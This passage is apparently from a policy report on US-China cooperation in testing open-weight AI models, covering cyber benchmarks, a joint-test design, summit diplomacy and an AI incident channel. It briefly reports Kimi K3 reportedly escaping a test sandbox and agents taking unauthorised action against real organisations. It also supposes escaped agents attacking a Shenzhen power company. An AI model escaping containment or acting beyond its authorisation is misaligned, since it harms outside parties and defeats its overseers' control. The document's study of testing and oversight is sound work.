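*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot published the weights. The institutes could run only some of their usual hacking tests because of the way K3 was hosted. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32 percent and the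 leading American models 76 percent, according to The Decoder.

The institutes switched off the American models' filters for these tests, so the comparison shows what each model can do, not what the public can get from it. It would be hard to call this result biased against Moonshot, because it shows the American models to be more dangerous.

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24.4 percent in the joint report two weeks later. The three-point gap is larger than the margin of error CAISI gave, but differences in setup could easily explain it. If close partners can differ by that much on a public test, American and Chinese testers should expect to differ by more, and neither side should take a small discrepancy as a sign of cheating.

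Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that technical credibility like UK AISI's will do more than competition to govern powerful American and Chinese models. The institute tests both countries' models, but Britain is an American ally, and the British and American institutes agreed in 2024 to test models jointly and share their research. Beijing might find a Singaporean laboratory such as Neo Research easier to accept. According to Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*, the report that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment UK AISI had built came from an American firm, Frontier Security, and not from the institute.

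Chinese testers provide fewer direct comparisons. The government-linked study that Loke and Casper mention covered coding models in China. Concordia AI monitors leading models from both countries, but its index combines ability with safeguards, so its scores can't be compared with CAISI's. One of Anthropic's founders thought the Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 results resembled Anthropic's, which is encouraging but much weaker evidence than two laboratories getting the same score on the same model file. A Chinese study of gpt-oss as detailed as CAISI's study of GLM-5.2 would be a better test of whether the two countries can agree.

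### Sharing methods without sharing the danger

During the Cold War, the United States shared permissive action links, which are locks against unauthorised nuclear launches, with the Soviet Union. It did so because an accidental or rogue Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. RAND attributes this success partly to earlier contact between American and Soviet experts. The lack of such contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan, even though other conditions tended to favour it. By the same reasoning, American and Chinese testers should get to know each other now, even if they start with dull subjects.

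The comparison fails because a hacking test can also serve as training material, while a lock doesn't show its owner how to build a better bomb. RAND also cites the common technique of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which can teach the model to support either freedom and equality or Communist Party ideology. RAND concedes that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of these methods themselves, but thinks even a few months' delay could matter.

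However, much of a test is safe to share. UK AISI publishes its testing software, Inspect, which CAISI uses to test agents. A Chinese laboratory can download it too. The table applies RAND's caution to the main parts of a test, though the divisions are an interpretation.

| Part of the test | What a rival could gain | A reasonable way to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Software, settings and scoring rules | Very little | Publish them |
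| Tasks based on maths, ordinary programming or flaws already repaired | Practice material, most of it already public | Publish after the test |
| Jailbreaks that work | A way to misuse the model at once | Tell the developer privately and publish only the success rate |
| Methods of retraining a model to be more dangerous | A recipe for doing it | Report the cost and the result, and keep the recipe |
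| Dangerous biology questions with answers | Knowledge that may be hard to find elsewhere | Keep them; each country writes its own |

If each country used its own secret biology questions, their scores would be harder to compare. The testers could reduce this problem by also giving every model a shared set of harmless questions of similar difficulty. If the two teams' results matched on the shared questions but differed on the secret ones, the secret questions would be the likely cause.

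### What a credible joint test would look like

Each country would submit a model of its own that is already public, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Both teams would test both models, so that neither country appeared only as the suspect. Before testing, they would confirm that they had identical files by comparing digital fingerprints, short codes that change if anyone alters a file.

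The two teams would first agree on the settings, the scoring and the amount of computing allowed for each task. The computing limit matters because UK AISI found that raising the usual limits changes how capable a model appears. Each team would write half the harmless tasks and give them to a laboratory in a third country. That laboratory would publish cryptographic hashes of the task files, so that nobody could change a question unnoticed after seeing the scores.

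The teams would then work separately, testing each model as published and again after trying to remove its refusals. They would exchange scores only when both had finished. If the scores agreed within a margin set in advance, that would show the method worked, regardless of how the models scored. If not, the teams could check each other's settings and rerun the tests, which is the main advantage of using published weights.

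A second exercise could measure how well the testers find hidden behaviour. Each team would train a harmless trigger into some copies of a small model, perhaps a phrase that makes the model answer in rhyme, and leave other copies unchanged. The other team would try to identify the altered copies. If it found only three of 20 triggers, both governments would know not to rely on a test that found nothing in a full-sized model.

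The tests would have to run without an internet connection. In 2026, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. If a model under test at CAISI attacked a company in Shenzhen, Chinese officials might well mistake it for an American operation, so each team would also need a contact it could call on the other side.

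Existing international bodies could supply some of the rules. The network of government testing institutes launched in 2024 has published a list of good testing practices, according to NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI. MacCarthy and Schonander regret that China wasn't among the network's first members, but Chinese laboratories could follow the same practices without joining. The two teams should also agree to publish all the scores together, including any that embarrass the country that submitted the model, without comments from ministers.

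## Where rivals have cooperated on safety

American and Chinese officials plan to exchange methods for testing AI models, but they have not announced a joint test of any model, open or closed. Since 2023 the two governments have issued declarations, met occasionally and planned an AI incident channel. None of this limits what a developer may publish. Scientists and companies have dealt with open weights more directly, though their efforts also depend on voluntary cooperation.

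### Declarations and talks before 2026

In November 2023, Britain brought the two governments together at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park. Three more diplomatic efforts followed within about a year.

| Effort | Who took part | What they agreed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and countries should study the risks together | More summits and an international scientific report |
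| Geneva talks, May 2024 | American and Chinese officials | Nothing beyond an exchange of views | No second round under President Biden |
| Two UN resolutions, March and July 2024 | The United States led the first and China the second, and each co-sponsored the other's | To promote safe and trustworthy AI, and to help developing countries build their own AI skills | The General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025 |
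| Statement on nuclear command, November 2024 | Biden and Xi | People should control any decision to use nuclear weapons | A broader understanding between Trump and Xi in 2026 |

None of the four was legally binding, and none set conditions for publishing weights. The governments at Bletchley expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, where open-weight models also cause the most worry, but did not distinguish between open and closed models. China and the United States then stopped signing the same summit statements for a while. China did not join the ministerial statement in Seoul in May 2024, and the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's statement in February 2025, which China supported.

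The statement on nuclear command had the narrowest subject. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, calls it a signed agreement, but the two governments announced it in their accounts of a meeting in Lima, with no treaty or way to check compliance. The United States also gave up very little, since it had adopted the same policy in 2022.

Werbach, who teaches at the Wharton School, compares making advanced AI safe to preventing accidental nuclear war, which even Cold War enemies wanted. He acknowledges that the comparison may fail because many dangerous uses of AI have military or intelligence value, and neither government is likely to give up its own ability to find unknown software flaws. The two governments would therefore find it hard to make binding promises about hacking, the best-documented misuse of open-weight models.

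He thinks the two countries could still usefully work together on open models, for example by researching "kill switches" or digital fingerprints that reveal which model an attacker used. Fingerprints look more promising, because a criminal with the weights would want to remove a kill switch.

### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and AsiaOne reports that they will meet again in Miami in mid-December. Before the Beijing summit, American media reported that the agenda would include misuse of open models by non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. In the results they announced later, the two governments referred only to AI risks in general. Bessent said in September that he expected the talks to cover both open and closed models, which is the clearest official sign that open models remained on the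 agenda.

There was also talk of "minimum guardrails", but no outcome announced so far specifies which models they would cover or what developers would have to do, so the phrase has no definite meaning yet. By November, Bessent was describing an exchange of testing practices, which would let each country keep its own rules. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

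#### The September dialogue

The two governments held their first AI dialogue of Trump's second term in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, and Bessent led it, according to Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. They also lead the trade negotiations, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the AI dialogue took place during the eighth round of those talks.

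The advantage of this arrangement is that the trade negotiators meet often and have both presidents' attention, whereas the Geneva talks stopped after one round. But it also ties AI safety to disputes over tariffs and chips, in which either side may withhold cooperation on safety as leverage. The current trade truce needs renewing by 10 January 2027. If it collapses, the officials responsible for AI safety will also be conducting the trade war.

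#### Two accounts of the same agreement

At the Washington summit, Trump and Xi approved the AI incident channel and a continuing dialogue. The two governments described the results in similar terms, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But their wording and later statements show some differences.

| Subject | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
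| Name of the talks | China-US AI Dialogue | Super Intelligence Dialogue; the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term |
| Incident channel | A two-way channel for AI incidents | A direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents |
| Purpose of the talks | To exchange views on AI's risks and benefits | To guard against shared risks, prevent misunderstandings and compare ways of testing models before release |
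| Global rules | The UN should be the main forum | Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" |

The difference over the name matters only if it affects what the talks cover. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, even though the term, taken literally, might seem to leave out a fraud ring using a small downloaded model.

Views on global rules are harder to reconcile. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman was asked whether the bilateral dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide. He said that China supported the UN as the main channel and was also willing to keep talking to the United States. He called the dialogue part of a stable relationship based on respect and reciprocity. By that reasoning, China could suspend the dialogue if it felt that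 the United States had stopped showing respect.

At the Shenzhen summit, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" but said it needed watching, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He could accept a dialogue that placed no obligations on American companies without contradicting himself, but a common rule on publishing weights would be much harder to reconcile with that view.

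#### The round due in November

Whether the next round took place is unconfirmed. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and 聯合新聞網 gave the date as 27 November. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri's commentary in the Chinese business publication Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the round as scheduled for that month. Neither government appears to have announced a result by early December. Officials may have met quietly. The presidents' meeting on 19 November was a separate event.

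#### Shenzhen and the chip controls

In Shenzhen, Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times (2026). Bessent went further the next day, saying the presidents had agreed on human involvement in any major military operation. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned human control but no limits on military systems, and raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither government had explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

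The understanding has little to do with open weights. It could cover an army that ran a downloaded model in its drones, but not a militia that did the same.

The summit followed several unfriendly moves over technology. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued its new limits on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, which took effect on the day the presidents met. The United States had signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. When a reporter asked whether the agreement would affect the summit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman objected to "closed and exclusive" circles in AI but said the two sides were still in contact about the meeting (Zeng, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

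China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate over the chip rule, but the summit went ahead, and China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting. So the new controls did not stop the presidents from discussing AI safety. That is encouraging but weak evidence that the dialogue can survive a serious quarrel, because Xi had other reasons to stay on good terms with Trump. Analysts in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* say Beijing hopes Trump will restrain officials who want even tighter controls. Bessent's own department helped draft the latest controls, according to the same article.

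### What the incident channel could do about open models

The governments have not publicly defined an "incident". Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether the term includes a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash, and who will answer on each side. Two hypothetical cases illustrate why these questions matter especially for open weights.

In the first case, AI agents at an American laboratory escape a test and enter a Shenzhen power company's computers. Chinese officials see an attack coming from the United States and can't tell whether Washington ordered it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, thinks a hotline could help in a case like this. American officials could identify the laboratory, have it stop the agents and send China the logs. China would still have to decide whether to believe them, but it could check the logs.

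In the second case, someone alters Z.ai's GLM-5.3, runs it on rented servers in a third country and attacks a hospital in Ohio. American officials call Beijing. Chinese officials don't know who did it, and Z.ai has no logs and no way to switch off the copy. Chinese officials can truthfully deny that China was responsible, but a government behind such an attack could issue the same denial.

The call could still be useful. Chinese officials could check whether the same attacker had hit hospitals in China, ask Alibaba's ModelScope to remove the altered model, and pass on what Z.ai knew about its weaknesses. But the channel would have to accept warnings about dangerous models as well as attacks in progress, and the people answering would need to reach developers and hosting sites quickly, which a diplomat might not be able to do.

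The two sides would need to reserve calls for serious attacks. AI agents now carry out so many attacks that officials would soon ignore the channel if it were used for every one. The channel would also be of little help when the attackers worked for one of the two governments. If Beijing stood behind a group like Vapor Panda, Chinese officials would be very unlikely to help American investigators identify it.

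### Scientists

Scientists from the two countries have agreed on more than their governments have, including some points directly about open weights. Four efforts have brought these scientists together.

The governments at Bletchley supported what became the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The United States and China were among the roughly 30 countries that nominated advisers for the first full edition, published in January 2025. The report describes risks without recommending how governments should respond. The 2026 edition accepts that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk, as Tse and colleagues note in their framework for open-weight developers.

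The *Singapore Consensus* came from an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 researchers, including some from leading American laboratories and Chinese universities. It lists the safety research they thought most urgent, such as ways to build trustworthy systems, measure their risks and keep control of them after release. Agreeing on research priorities was easier than agreeing on rules would have been, because nobody had to give up a product.

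The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior scientists from China and the West, began in 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants called for red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or helping people make weapons of mass destruction. They met again in Shanghai in July 2025. The Chinese and American governments have not jointly adopted the red lines, although developers in both countries now test for some of the same dangers.

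The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, including American and Chinese scientists. The General Assembly created it in 2025, and in February 2026 the United States voted against appointing its members. In a preliminary report, the panel calls for shared, standardised limits on acceptable risk, according to Tse and colleagues.

The UN panel, the *International AI Safety Report* and the *Singapore Consensus* all treat the risks of open weights as urgent and the benefits as worth preserving. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because many people and studies contribute to more than one of them. Bengio, for example, also took part in the Singapore meeting and the International Dialogues.

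The agreement also doesn't settle the hardest question, which is how much added danger would justify withholding a model. An American and a Chinese scientist could sign all of these documents and still disagree about whether Moonshot should have published Kimi K3. Tse and colleagues say there is no consensus on how to manage the risks of open-weight models, and that nobody had previously set danger limits designed for them.

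Still, scientific work of this kind gives officials from both countries a common vocabulary and a set of studies that neither government wrote alone. A Chinese regulator who wants stricter tests can cite an international report instead of an American demand.

### Companies

#### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The Chinese company Zhipu, now Z.ai, signed alongside OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Each company promised to decide what level of risk would be intolerable, explain how it would stay below that level, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not. They also agreed to publish their plans by the Paris summit in February 2025. The commitments covered open and closed models but had no separate rules for publishing weights, and a company that ignored them faced no penalty.

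Most of the large American signatories published a plan by the deadline, although xAI's was only a draft. Zhipu did not. The framework it wrote with Concordia AI appeared 21 months later, in November 2026, and only partly substitutes for a plan. It explains how developers in general should set danger limits but does not specify what test result would make Zhipu withhold its next model.

Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 is more reassuring, and OpenAI's tests of a deliberately altered gpt-oss offer similar evidence from the United States. Both developers did safety work before giving up control of the weights, which matters more than whether they had published a plan on time. But both eventually released their models, so neither case shows whether a company would withhold an unsafe one. A promise to do so is tested only when a model fails its safety checks, and outsiders rarely learn of such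 cases.

It is also unclear how much the Seoul commitments changed. OpenAI and Anthropic already had safety plans in 2023, and Z.ai had commercial and regulatory reasons for caution by 2026. The commitments probably did more for companies without a plan, because they set a date by which outsiders could ask for one.

#### Cooperation among American rivals

American laboratories compete fiercely but cooperate on some safety matters through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In 2025 the members agreed to tell one another about flaws in their models, attempts to attack those models, and dangerous new abilities.

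Such warnings can help every member and put none at much of a disadvantage. If Google warns Anthropic of a jailbreak that also works on Claude, Anthropic can fix its filters before criminals use the jailbreak. Google loses little by sharing, because a scandal involving Claude could damage trust in Google's models too. After a warning about Llama, an open-weight model, Meta couldn't repair copies that people had already downloaded, but it could avoid repeating the flaw in its next model.

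The Forum has no Chinese members, and sharing information with Chinese companies would be harder. American companies trust the same courts to enforce confidentiality, and their government doesn't treat them as one another's enemies. They also cooperate partly against Chinese companies. Anthropic shares signs of distillation with other AI developers, and Moonshot's membership would be awkward if the group were exchanging evidence against it.

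#### Workshops in Paris and Shanghai

The most specific cooperation on open weights took place at two workshops in 2026. Concordia AI co-hosted one in Paris, at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. It hosted the other in Shanghai with FAR.AI, an American research organisation, during the World AI Conference. Tse and colleagues thank the participants in both workshops for helping with their framework. They also thank Stephen Casper, the US-based researcher who had argued for joint oversight of open-weight models.

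In the framework that the two workshops helped produce, a Chinese company that publishes some of the world's leading open models endorsed the view that such models need lower danger limits than closed ones. A US-based expert had commented on the draft. This result was more useful than most summit statements, although the framework is voluntary and no government signed anything at either workshop.

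The workshops covered a narrow subject and included people who understood it. Participants could discuss risks without revealing how to train a stronger model, and nobody had to delay a release to take part. An agreement between developers on what to do with a dangerous model would require much more of them.

### Why some cooperation lasts

The more successful efforts tend to cover a narrow subject, cost companies little and give neither side new capabilities. The table compares them with two earlier agreements that had problems and with a possible limit on open releases.

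| Case | Narrow subject? | Cost | Transfer of capability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on nuclear command | Yes | Almost none | None | Both governments endorsed it, but neither can check it |
| Workshops on open weights | Yes | Little | Little | Detailed advice for developers |
| Frontier Model Forum | Fairly | Little | Some, among companies that trust the same courts | A continuing exchange of warnings |
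| Promise not to steal trade secrets, 2015 | Yes | High for anyone profiting from the theft | None | Short-lived |
| Military talks on safety at sea | Yes | Almost none | None | Suspended in 2022, resumed in 2024 |
| Limits on publishing dangerous weights | Could be | High, especially for Chinese companies | Some, if the two sides share tests | No agreement |

The 2015 promise fits the pattern because it was narrow but asked people to give up something valuable. The distrust that Kimmel blames for its failure probably mattered too. A limit on open-weight releases would also require a sacrifice, since companies would lose users and revenue by holding back, but it would avoid the problem of distrust because each government could see whether the other's companies had published a model.

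The talks on safety at sea had all three advantages and still broke down. They are held under an agreement that the United States and China signed in 1998 to reduce the risk of accidents between ships and aircraft. The meetings stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and resumed in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*. Beijing suspended them to protest against the visit, although safety at sea was no less important to sailors than before.

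So a modest, technical subject makes cooperation easier to begin but doesn't protect it from a political crisis. A 20-month break like that one would be especially damaging to talks about AI. Moonshot went from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro in 16 months, so officials could return to models that barely resembled the ones they had discussed.

The talks did recover, and the two sides have since met twice a year. They met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, at the same time as the Shenzhen summit and just after the new chip controls. A separate group on crisis communications had met in Washington earlier that month, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The militaries could restart an existing process with known procedures. The Geneva talks on AI, by contrast, had no second round, and a new dialogue began only after more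 than two years and a change of president.

Even military cooperation that demands little of either side can move slowly when officials in one government disagree. The US and Chinese militaries have been working on a memorandum to prevent accidents, which Beijing announced after the Washington summit. Progress has been slow because people in the US administration disagree, according to the Korea Times. The AI dialogue may face the same difficulty, since some of the officials involved want to cooperate with China on AI safety while others want to ban Chinese open models.

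Agreements that demand little also succeed because governments and companies more easily keep promises to do what they would have done anyway. The United States already planned to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, and scientists already wanted to publish research priorities. A high success rate among such agreements is therefore little evidence that the two governments could keep one that required them to give something up.

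The two countries could cooperate most easily on open weights through work like that of the Frontier Model Forum, such as warning each other about an altered model that criminals were using. Neither would lose sales by sending such a warning. Exchanging full hacking tests would be riskier, and limiting releases would require the biggest sacrifice. Starting with warnings might build the trust needed for something harder, but the two sides might also complete the easier work without resolving the main dispute.

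### Whether talk has replaced action

Sceptics can point to how little the United States and China have achieved together on AI safety. In the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, Dylan Welch wrote just before the Washington summit that recent engagement between the two countries had produced little except frustration. He noted that they have different priorities, politics and business models. Three years after the Bletchley summit, they had not agreed on any test that a model must pass before anyone publishes its weights. In that time, Chinese developers went from having few users abroad to supplying most of the models that people build on.

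Talks may also let leaders look responsible without upsetting their companies. Trump can point to the dialogue while opposing new guardrails, and Xi can call for human control while Chinese companies publish ever larger models. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, said that summit diplomacy was unlikely to change the relationship in substance and that people "need not harbour excessive illusions", according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Kyle Chan of Brookings said an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to an AFP report in the same newspaper.

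In the Caixin commentary, Abiri calls the incident channel a good first step but notes that incident reports help only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system. This makes particular sense for open weights, because a developer cannot recall them after an incident.

Supporters of dialogue reply that both governments need working contacts before a crisis. The Washington summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts still thought it important that the two sides had set up working groups that could keep disputes from escalating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Despite his low expectations, Welch also thinks the talks could lay the foundation for more serious coordination as the dangers become more obvious. That argument became easier to believe after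 several incidents in the summer of 2026 in which American and Chinese models acted outside the limits of their tests.

There is also little sign that the talks displaced other action on AI. While their officials were arranging the dialogue, China drafted export controls on AI and the United States began voluntary testing of high-risk models. Trump resisted stronger guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead, and he would presumably have done so without the talks. Chinese companies had commercial reasons to publish their models either way.

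The sceptics are therefore right that the governments have achieved little, but they have not shown that dialogue is the cause. The next year should provide a better test. If the two sides name the people who will answer the incident channel, define an incident and run a practice call about an altered open-weight model, the talks will have produced something that neither country could have built alone. It will be hard to defend the talks as preparation if three more rounds end only with an announcement that the two sides will meet again.
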